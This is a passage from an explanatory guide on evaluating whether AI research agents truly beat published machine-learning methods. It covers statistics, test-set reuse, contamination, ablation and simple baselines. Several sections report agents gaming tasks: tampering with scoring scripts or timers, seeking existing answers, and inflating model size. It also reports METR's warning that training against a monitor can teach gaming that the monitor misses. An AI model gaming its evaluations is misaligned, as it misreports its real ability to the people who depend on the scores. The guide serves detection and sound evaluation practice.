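*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) found that this is normal. It examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. One repository has two scoring procedures, which makes 51 in total. Of these, 31 drop failures without showing a count, 11 fold them into the score, and 9 log them somewhere else.

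Masters and colleagues also regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks under different rules, and scores changed by as much as 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. An agent graded under the looser definition could gain 20 points on rivals graded under the stricter one without any change to its code. They propose publishing the full record of every run, along with the scoring rule and a list of what it leaves out, so that others can apply a different rule later.

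The most useful thing to publish with a claimed win over a published method is a table with one row per task. Each row should give the raw scores of the starting code, the re-run reference and the agent, in the metric's own units, and the best possible score if it is known. It should also give the time budget, the number of runs and the number that failed. The table should include tasks on which the agent lost. A reader can then calculate the difference in points, the relative gain and the gap closed, as well as the error reduction if the best possible score is known. The logarithmic score also requires the worst score that any agent got, Elo ratings require the other agents' scores, and the probability of improvement requires the result of every run. An evaluator who reports one of these should publish that data too.

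If a headline number is needed, the evaluator should choose the formula before seeing the results. For accuracy and similar metrics, no single formula suits every purpose. But the median gain, reported with the number of wins and losses, is hard to distort, and the mean can go beside it. For speed, the evaluator can use the geometric mean instead. The result at the start of this section would then read, "98.5 against 98.0 for the re-run reference, from starting code at 90, with a maximum of 100."

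## Ruling out chance, reuse of the test set and broken rules

An agent that scores 98.5 against a published method's 98.0 may still not have beaten it. If the evaluator ran each program only once, luck could easily account for the half-point difference. The agent may also have scored so many versions on the same test set that one happened to suit it, or raised its score in a way the task's rules forbid. Rerunning both programs with new seeds addresses luck but not a broken rule, because a program that bypasses the task usually gets the same high score with every seed.

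### The best of many identical runs

Reporting only the best of many runs can make a program appear to have improved when only the seed has changed. For example, if a program's scores are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 20 runs will on average score about 0.75 points above the program's true mean.

In general, the expected best of n runs is μ + cₙσ, where μ is the program's average score, σ is its standard deviation, and cₙ depends only on the number of runs:

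| Identical runs | cₙ | False gain if σ is 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

Tuning also picks the best of many trials, but a better learning rate, unlike a lucky seed, still works when someone runs the program again.

An agent's search mixes real gains with lucky ones. Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a program and scores each once. The versions' true averages have a standard deviation τ of 0.2 points, and random seeds add noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.4 points. The best score will be about 1.1 points above the average score. On average, only a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. Here the fraction is 0.04 / 0.20, or one fifth, so the winning version is about 0.2 points better than average, and the other 0.9 points would disappear in a rerun with new seeds.

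The four wins in AIRS-Bench may be partly luck, because one lucky run out of at least 140 was enough to win a task. Many of those runs crashed or used poor methods, so the bias from picking the best run is probably smaller than it would be for 140 runs of the same method. Rerunning the four winning programs with new seeds would show how much of each lead was luck.

### Fresh seeds on both sides

To remove this bias, the evaluator freezes both programs, chooses seeds that nobody used during development, and runs both programs with each seed. For the bird classifier and its tuned reference, the results might look like this:

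| Seed | Reference | Agent's program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 81.9% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 81.5% | 82.1% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 81.6% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 81.4% | 81.8% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 82.2% | 0.5 |

The average difference d is 0.50 points, and the standard deviation s of the five differences is 0.10. The 95% interval for the true difference is

d ± t × s / √n

With five seeds, t is 2.78 and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.62, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the lead. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between 0.27 and 0.73. Pairing helps here because some seeds produce better results for both programs, perhaps through the order of the photographs. If two programs use their random numbers differently, the same seed may affect them in unrelated ways, in which case pairing does not help.

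The evaluator needs more seeds to confirm a smaller lead. If both programs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds and pairing doesn't help, 12 seeds per program give about an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 0.5 points. A lead of 0.25 points needs more than 40 per program for the same chance.

New seeds don't show whether the choice of test photographs favoured the agent. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use an exact test for this kind of luck. It considers only the examples on which one program is right and the other wrong. Two equally good programs should each win about half of these. If there are M such examples and the agent's program wins n₊ of them, the probability of a result at least that good by chance is

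p = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊)

where Bin(M, ½) is the number of heads in M tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the bird test has 5,000 photographs. The half-point lead is then 25 photographs, and it might come from 163 that only the agent's program got right and 138 that only the reference did. In that case p is about 0.08, which is weak evidence. With 20,000 photographs and the same proportions, p would be about 0.002.

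### What three seeds can settle

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, compared several of them in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Over eight days, an agent proposed 99 rewrites of a simpler agent's code, and the system kept seven of them. Weco then ran the starting agent, two of the improved ones and its own hand-built agent on FML-bench, with three seeds per task:

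| Agent | Average improvement on FML-bench | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15.0% | 0.9 |
| Improved agent, step 47 | 19.7% | 1.2 |
| Improved agent, step 85 | 19.9% | 1.1 |
| Weco's hand-built agent | 19.6% | 1.0 |

The last improved agent leads the hand-built one by 0.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about √(1.1² + 1.0²) = 1.5 points, five times the lead. With this much noise, a true lead of 0.3 points would need about 300 seeds per agent to reach two standard errors. The last improved agent's lead over the starting agent is 4.9 points, more than three standard errors. That is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, even though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

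Averages can hide a difference in reliability. On a weather-forecasting task, both improved agents gained about 0.8 on a scale of forecasting skill, with almost no variation between seeds. The hand-built agent averaged 0.40 with a standard error of 0.19, and it reached a comparable solution on at most one of three seeds. Someone who compared only the best runs might have concluded that the agents performed equally well.

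An evaluator also has to decide what to repeat. Retraining the submitted program with new seeds tests only the method. Showing that one agent is better at research than another requires repeating each agent's whole search, which takes far more computing. Weco repeated whole searches to test whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. The improved agent and the hand-built one each directed three searches of 50 steps, and their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Weco says the result is inconclusive and would be too expensive to settle.

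### Repeated scoring on one test set

An agent learns something about the test examples from each score it sees. When it bases the next version on that score, that version starts to fit those particular examples, even if the agent never sees them. FML-bench therefore hides the test scores until the end. But many searches use the same examples to choose changes and to report progress, and researchers do the same when they work on a public benchmark for years.

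Standard statistical corrections only partly solve this. They require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, which deals with lucky picks and with the errors that accumulate over many rounds. But as Sun and colleagues point out, they assume that nobody chose the candidates by looking at the test data. An agent violates that assumption when it adapts its 50th program to the test scores of the first 49.

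Their method, REUSE, hides the scores from the agent. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes and learns only which one the evaluator accepted, if any. The evaluator can then count every history of decisions that the agent could have seen. If p of the previous t − 1 rounds ended in an acceptance, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose those p rounds. For any given history, the next candidates don't depend on the test data in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid. The evaluator divides a total error probability α among all the tests that could arise:

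δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

With α at 0.05 and eight candidates per round, a comparison in the first round gets an error probability of 0.0016. A comparison in round 50, after three acceptances, gets about 10⁻¹⁴. If the test has 10,000 examples and the two programs disagree on a tenth of them, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about 1.2 points in the first round and 2.6 points in the fiftieth. The bird classifier's half-point lead would be too small to detect reliably in either round.

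Sun and colleagues tested the method by having a small language model improve a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, reusing the same 2,000 test examples. They measured the true gains on 50,000 separate examples and repeated the experiment with 30 seeds. They counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on the separate examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | True final gain | Amount by which the reused test overstated it | False acceptances, all seeds |
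|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 points | 0.43 | 75 of about 390 |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 6.45 points | 0.31 | 4 of about 190 |
| 5% shared equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 2.35 points | 0.21 | 0 of about 40 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0.05 | 0 of about 95 |

Accepting the highest score produced a classifier as good as the one from REUSE, although almost a fifth of the accepted changes were useless or harmful. Someone who only wants a good classifier therefore loses little by reusing the test set. But an overstatement of 0.43 points would account for most of a claimed half-point improvement over a published method. With 10,000 test examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

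The experiment covers one dataset and fairly simple programs. Some of the changes counted as false must have had true effects too close to zero to classify reliably, even with 50,000 examples.

### Why the damage is often small

Evidence from human researchers suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than it could in theory. When researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, scores fell, but most of the improvements from one method to another carried over.

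Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and tested it with agents based on Claude Opus. Good methods usually combine familiar choices, so another expert can rebuild them from a short description. Such a description is too short to capture the peculiarities of thousands of test examples.

In one experiment, an agent improved a model for up to several hundred rounds and saw its score on the validation data each time. A second agent summarised the resulting method in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A third had to rebuild the method from this summary and the training data, without the first agent's code or any validation data. Over eight datasets, 38 of 41 rebuilt models came within 5% of the original's score or beat it. Without a summary, the third agent did only as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries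 did contain the improvements.

They then repeated the searches with less feedback. The agent learned only whether each model was better than the best so far, and it did as well on all eight datasets as it had with full scores. A yes-or-no answer also makes it possible to calculate how far the score on n reused examples can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

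√[ ln(2N / δ) / (2n) ]

where N is the number of possible histories of answers. With 5,000 examples and 50 attempts, the first model has one possible history and a margin of 2.4 points. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million, and the margin is 4.7 points. (The calculation splits a total δ of 0.05 equally among seven improvements.) A sharper formula for classification gives margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset. The actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points.

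Given these results, reuse of the test set is unlikely to explain a win of ten points, but it could explain a win of half a point, especially on a small test set. For a classifier with 82% accuracy, a 5% shortfall is about four points, or eight times the bird classifier's lead, so a rebuilt model could lose the whole lead and still count as a match.

When the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at any cost, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 points in the searches. Bertran and colleagues again had a fresh agent rebuild each method, this time from up to 128 tokens. The rebuilt models fell clearly short of the validation scores in all 38 cases, and in 6 of the other 64. An evaluator can use the same procedure when a result looks too good, but can learn little from it about overfitting that is subtler than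 the kind they provoked.

### Contamination

The agent's language model may have seen the test data or the reference solution in training, and none of these limits on feedback protects against such contamination. If it has occurred, the guarantee of Sun and colleagues does not hold, because it requires test examples independent of everything the agent started with.

A model trained on the paper behind a withheld method may reproduce the method from memory. If its training data included later papers on the same dataset, it may be able to reproduce several methods that beat the reference. An agent can also download a pretrained network whose training data included the test photographs. None of this breaks a rule unless the evaluator has forbidden it, but it makes a score less informative about research ability. For this reason, Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained networks on tasks such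 as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think their agents didn't rely on memorised data. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the rebuilt models got worse when the summaries became too short. This makes wholesale recall less likely, but an agent that partly remembered what works on a dataset would also improve step by step, since it would still have to write and debug the code. They acknowledge that their experiments don't settle the question and recommend using data collected after the model's training ended.

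Choosing papers by publication date alone is weak protection against a model having seen them in training. DeltaML-Bench uses papers from after January 2024, but the two models it tested came out in 2025, so their training data could include many of those papers. For the bird classifier, an evaluator could photograph the same species this month and score both programs on the new pictures. If both lose three points, the new pictures are harder, but if only the agent's program does, its lead probably depended on the old pictures.

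### Success and gaming in DeltaML-Bench

Specification gaming means raising the score in a way that the task's rules or purpose exclude. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) reports it alongside the success rate. The benchmark's 48 tasks come from papers with public code, in fields such as computer vision, forecasting and chemistry. The agent receives the paper, its code, the data and the published score, and has only one submission to beat that score.

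They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each inside two agent programs. One, Modular, is adapted from an agent METR used for RE-Bench. The other, ARG, which they built themselves, searches a tree of solutions and analyses its failures. Each combination had four runs of up to six hours per task, and then two runs of up to 12 hours.

| Model and agent program | Success, 6 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
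|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |

In three of the four Modular results, the audit flagged more runs for gaming than succeeded.

The success rates are weak evidence of better methods. A run succeeds if its score is above the published one by any amount, so a lucky seed can be enough. Nobody re-ran the published methods for comparison. Before including a task, the builders checked only that training would start on one GPU, and people had 15 to 20 minutes per paper to get it to start. The large gains are concentrated in a few tasks. In every configuration, the five tasks with the largest gains account for at least 58% of the total improvement, and the median task shows no improvement in six of the eight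 configurations.

In the audit that produced the gaming rates, software searches the submitted code for invented results and checks that training left the expected files and logs. A language model then grades the record of the whole run, and another can examine the code. Moukpe and colleagues didn't measure how often the audit flags an honest run or misses a dishonest one. Missing training files alone are enough to invalidate a submission, so some of the 47.9% may be careless work rather than gaming.

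The audit flagged none of the 576 ARG runs, and this result is just as hard to interpret. It is unlikely to be luck. ARG may prevent gaming, but it may also produce files and logs that pass the audit whether or not there was gaming. Its builders also designed the benchmark and the audit, and they ran no ablation to test which of ARG's components mattered. They say that other people need to repeat the result with other tasks and audits.

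### METR's findings on research tasks

Gaming seems to be more common on research tasks than on ordinary programming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3, a model from that spring. (Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming.) METR found it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its collection of general software tasks, and in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench cases all came from three tasks, as METR's breakdown shows:

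| Task | Runs with gaming | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program for a graphics processor | 6 | 24 |
| Build a system that solves programming contests | 12 | 28 |
| Speed up a script for training a language model | 21 | 21 |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 | 128 |

Broadly, the model interfered with the scoring or the timer, or looked for existing answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the agent could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. METR also notes that RE-Bench tasks are harder and use different agent software.

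Telling the model not to cheat hardly helped. METR tried several instructions on the training-script task, with 20 runs for each. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, the gaming rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. The difference is three runs out of 20, so it may well be chance, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. The human experts who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who gamed a task in this way.

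METR found the RE-Bench cases by inspecting unusually high scores and then reading every run of the three tasks affected. For HCAST, it had another language model look for suspicious runs, which people then checked. On a set of runs by an older model, both methods found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. Neither method is enough alone, and METR thinks its counts may be much too low.

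The agent's own notes are often the easiest evidence to use. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents work on three artificial machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that they are free to ignore. In a large majority of the runs where agents took the shortcut, they named it or questioned the method in writing. This may not last, as METR warns that training a model against a monitor can teach it to game tasks in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

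Some scores are misleading even though the agent did nothing that a monitor would call cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* counts a fast GPU program as reward hacking if it crashes in real training or loses at least half of its speed-up there. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the last improved one, compared with 39% for the hand-built agent. Each percentage is out of 38 cases, so the last improved agent and the hand-built one differ by only three cases.

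How an evaluator counts gamed runs can matter more than anything else in the analysis. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on the treatment of those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
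| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the gamed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting gamed runs as failures is still the best rule for a claimed win over a published method, because in those runs the agent hasn't shown a method that works. The evaluator should also report the number of gamed runs, since an agent that games a third of its runs might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

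### The order of the checks

An evaluator should check for broken rules before running the program with new seeds, because if the program games the task, even a precise average over 20 runs won't show whether it beat the published method.

1. Before the agent starts, write down what it may use and what counts as a violation. Keep the test data and the final scoring program where the agent can't read or change them. Even well-meant changes to the scoring matter. One of Weco's improved agents patched a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed.

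2. Run the submitted source code from the beginning on a clean machine, with a separate copy of the scoring program, as Chi and colleagues did in AI4AI-Bench. A score that depended on files left over from the agent's session will not reappear.

3. Search the agent's notes and logs for violations, with a language model to help. A person who knows the task then reads every flagged run, the highest-scoring runs and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives some idea of what the other searches miss.

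4. Freeze the agent's program and the tuned reference, run both with fresh seeds, and report the average paired difference with its interval.

5. Score both programs once on examples that neither the agent nor its language model can have seen, and apply the exact test to the examples on which they disagree. If the lead survived the new seeds but disappears here, the likely cause is reuse or contamination of the old test set, or new examples that differ from the old ones in some way that matters to the method.

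## Finding what caused the gain and whether it holds elsewhere

If the agent's program keeps its lead with fresh seeds and on new examples, it is better than the reference on that task. Those reruns don't show why, because they test the program as a whole. An agent has usually changed many things, and it may credit the wrong one in its write-up, as happened with the bird classifier. To find the cause, the evaluator has to build and run versions of the reference that include only some of the agent's changes.

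### Dividing up a gain

Suppose an agent improves a program that sorts news articles by topic, and it credits the gain to a new way of weighting rare words. The evaluator measures four programs:

| Program | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, published settings | 80.0% | |
| Reference, tuned | 82.1% | 2.1 points |
| Agent's full method without the weighting | 82.8% | 0.7 points |
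| Agent's full method | 83.0% | 0.2 points |

Of the 3.0-point gain, tuning explains 2.1 points, the agent's other changes explain 0.7 and the weighting explains 0.2. The agent has built a better classifier, but the weighting, which is the idea in its write-up, accounts for only a fifteenth of the improvement.

The 0.7-point gain may have several causes. Perhaps the agent trained a larger model for twice as long and fixed a bug in how the program splits words. The evaluator can give the tuned reference the same training time and model size. If the reference then reaches 82.6%, the longer training and larger model explain 0.5 of the 0.7 points, leaving 0.2 for the bug fix and anything else.

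Deleting a component can change more than the evaluator intended. If the named idea is a new layer, removing it also makes the model smaller, which alone may lower accuracy. Replacing it with an ordinary layer of the same size is better. Measuring a component's small share of the gain also takes many seeds. If each program's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.16 points, so the true effect of the weighting, measured at 0.2 points, could easily be zero.

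### When the changes interact

Subtraction works only if each change adds the same amount whatever else is in the program. Two changes, A and B, can break this rule in opposite ways:

| Program | Either change is enough | Both changes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 82% | 82% |
| A only | 83% | 82% |
| B only | 83% | 82% |
| A and B | 83% | 83% |

In the middle column, A and B might be two ways to prevent overfitting. Removing either one from the full program doesn't change the score, so an ordinary ablation would make both look useless, although removing both would lower the score by a point. In the right-hand column, A might be a higher learning rate and B a layer that keeps training stable at that rate. Removing either one lowers the score by a full point, so the effects measured by the ablation add up to two points when the total gain is one.

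The evaluator can measure the interaction from all four scores:

interaction = score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B) + score(neither)

It is −1 in the middle column and +1 in the right-hand column. If it is zero, subtraction gives the right answer. If not, the gain can still be split using the Shapley value, which averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added. This gives A and B half a point each in both columns. These shares add up to the total gain, but they don't show whether one of the changes can be removed, which is what a user most wants to know. The method also needs 2ᵏ programs for k changes, or 1,024 for ten changes. A practical compromise is to test the named idea and a few of the largest other changes in every combination, and to publish all the scores.

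The agent chose its settings with the weighting in place, so they may suit the program less well without it. If the evaluator retunes the 82.8% version and it reaches 83.0%, the weighting contributed nothing. An ablation without retuning therefore tends to overstate the idea's contribution, and the shortened program needs its own tuning budget.

Ablation can also improve a method. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete for "speedrun" records, where the aim is to train a model in fewer steps, and then removed each component of the winning programs in turn. The most thorough round of removals shortened one record by about 20 steps because some components had been doing harm. The agent also retuned some settings in that round, which may explain part of the improvement. All the ablations together took only about 5% of the runs.

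### Restricting what the agent can change

An evaluator can also rule out some causes of a gain in advance. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as an optimizer or a training objective, and can edit only the code for that component. The benchmark restricts settings that all methods share, such as the number of passes through the data, and rejects any model with more parameters than the task allows.

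Every task includes at least three human methods, among them the best that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. They rewrote each method inside the region the agent may edit, and rejected or revised the task if any of them fell short of its published performance. This shows that a good method can be written within that region. To save computing, they shrank some tasks, but only if the human methods still ranked in the published order.

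On each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. A task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and its score is the geometric mean across them. A method that scores 80, 80 and 5 gets 32, although its ordinary average is 55. The best human method on each task averages 42.6 instead of 50, mainly because different methods do best in different settings.

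The agents could read the full code of the human methods. They had 20 actions, including at most three tests, and no web search.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human method | | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

An agent that had resubmitted the best human method would have beaten all five averages. In four of the 12 areas, at least one model beat the human methods. In optimisation and theory, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 50.1 against their 41.3. These models are no longer the strongest, and three tests are few compared with the 100 steps in FML-bench. But when Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more samples or rounds on a smaller group of tasks, the gains soon levelled off, and on the hardest task the model stayed below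 the best human method.

Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering optimisation. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. For these two, the strongest models, the comparison gives little support to the paper's conclusion that agents find tuning easier than invention.

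Without the limit on model size, average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents passed the best human method by enlarging their models. A paper could easily have credited such a gain to a new architecture. Letting the agents edit more of the code didn't help, because they often made changes that were unrelated to the task and lowered their scores.

Lyu and colleagues say these controls mean any gain can be attributed to the component under study. That is partly right, but a component has settings of its own. In an optimizer task, for example, the agent is still allowed to change the learning-rate schedule. It could win by tuning the schedule, and only a comparison with a tuned human method would reveal this. Experts who read the submissions found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus mostly searched over settings and presented the result as a new method.

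### Whether the agent's reasoning was needed

If most of a gain comes from settings, an algorithm without a language model might have found it. This became a public argument in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch. Zou and colleagues included this simple agent in FML-bench. The agent edits a file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, and each trial takes five minutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

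Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for good settings and architectures that companies have used for years. He answered that the older methods were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, a 2026 study of 10,000 experiments, has a title that supports his view, but it acknowledges that an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little beyond the classical tools.

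The early results looked a lot like tuning. Naihin and Fallah (2026), in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, break down an autoresearch run of 126 experiments that lowered a model's error at predicting text from 0.998 to 0.970 bits per byte. Halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) gave 0.012 of the improvement, adding layers gave 0.004, and a new learning rate for one part of the model gave 0.003. Changes to weight decay also helped. All of these are numerical settings that a tuning algorithm could have varied.

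In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared search methods directly. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's program, chose a range for each, and gave every method 24 hours of training time with each of three seeds. The original program scored about 0.991.

| Search method | Best error, average over seeds | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
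|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE and CMA-ES are the standard tuning algorithms mentioned earlier. The gap of 0.0002 between Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE is less than a tenth of the variation between seeds, so they tied, although Ferreira and colleagues write that Claude falls short. A tie is still a weak result for the agent, which could rewrite the whole program while TPE could only change 14 numbers. Random search got only about a quarter of TPE's improvement, partly because more than half of its trials crashed.

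The comparison favored the tuning algorithms in one way, since a person had already chosen sensible ranges for them and the agent needed none. But Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time the language models took to generate their responses. They also gave the models no tools for reading papers or documentation, so this agent was weaker than the one Karpathy described.

The top row is the best evidence that a language model added something. There, CMA-ES proposes every trial and the model can override 30% of them. In one case, the model replaced an odd batch size with one that suits the hardware and chose an attention pattern that needs less compute, using knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. But the strongest model may not be necessary. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, used in 10% of trials, reached 0.9744, although that figure comes from two seeds and is the best result from the five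 proportions tried. A 27-billion-parameter model that controlled 80% of trials reached 0.9902, hardly better than the original program.

Karpathy responded to the criticism in a Hacker News thread, *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026). He conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent seems to default to something like tuning. For a second round, he told it to take inspiration from modded-nanogpt, a project for training a small model quickly. The agent then also wrote new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers, and some of it helped. Those changes lay outside any list of 14 settings, so they are a good reply to the claim that the agent can only tune, although it made them after a person had told it where to look.

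### Simple search as a control

Even when a gain needs new code, it may not need an elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this by comparing two baselines with systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. The simpler baseline samples many programs from the same kind of model, with no feedback, and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, to generate the next batch, and repeats.

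| Type of task | System compared | Independent samples match or beat it | Repeated batches match or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions, 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristics for hard optimisation problems, 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The repeated batches also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably on a much smaller budget. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, so luck could have decided some of the comparisons with it. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple system did about as well as AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

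The problem formulation and hints that people supplied often mattered more than the search. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and the three systems that Gideoni and colleagues ran all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the program could search a larger class of functions, and all three of their systems reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain description.

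Feedback itself doesn't always help much. Naihin and Fallah asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 50 edits to Karpathy's program, which scored 1.056 unmodified on their hardware (lower is better). The best edit scored 1.032 without any record of earlier attempts and 1.038 with feedback. Feedback did improve the average score, from 1.122 to 1.066, as the model made fewer bad edits. With only one small model tested, the difference between the best scores may be chance.

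More complicated search strategies don't reliably help either. In FML-bench, where all the agents used GPT-5.4, autoresearch had an average normalised improvement of 0.192 and the far more complex AI Scientist v2 had 0.193. Zou and colleagues found that an agent that keeps only improvements works well when many small edits help, but tends to get stuck when few do. An agent that started this way and branched out when progress stopped did better than both autoresearch and AI Scientist v2.

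These controls remove different things, so an evaluator should choose among them according to the claim:

| Control | What a tie with the agent suggests |
|---|---|
| A tuning algorithm without a language model | Settings were enough to produce the gain |
| The same model, asked repeatedly without feedback | The model's prior knowledge was enough |
| The same model in a simple loop | The elaborate search strategy wasn't needed |
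| The same agent, without expert hints | The hints weren't needed |

A tie is evidence against a claim about the agent, but much weaker evidence against the new method. An algorithm that outperforms the published one is still an improvement even if it came from 50 independent requests to a language model.

### Other data, larger models and longer training

The division of a gain applies only to the conditions in which the evaluator measured it. A transfer test runs both methods under new conditions, preferably changing one thing at a time. For the news classifier, it might give these results:

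| Conditions | Tuned reference | Agent's method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Articles from other newspapers | 79.5% | 80.3% | 0.8 |
| Model ten times as large, old settings | 86.0% | 85.7% | −0.3 |
| Model ten times as large, both methods retuned | 86.4% | 86.6% | 0.2 |
| Training ten times as long | 83.9% | 84.0% | 0.1 |

The lead holds on different newspapers but mostly disappears with a larger model or longer training. The method's settings cause the poor result in the third row, which on its own would suggest that the method harms large models. Running the test both with and without retuning shows whether the problem is the method or its settings. The result without retuning matters to someone who wants to use the program as it is, and the retuned result matters to someone who wants to know whether the idea works.

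Autoresearch's agent found its changes on a model with 12 layers, and according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up and carried over to a model with 24. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. In the thread that hopechong opened, Karpathy reported that the second round cut it to 1.65 hours.

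This is better evidence than the loss after five minutes, because the larger model trained for much longer and had to reach a fixed standard. But the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, and a few may have done nothing, or even harm, at the larger size. The figure also compares the new program only with Karpathy's existing one, and a tuning algorithm working directly on the 24-layer model might have saved as much time.

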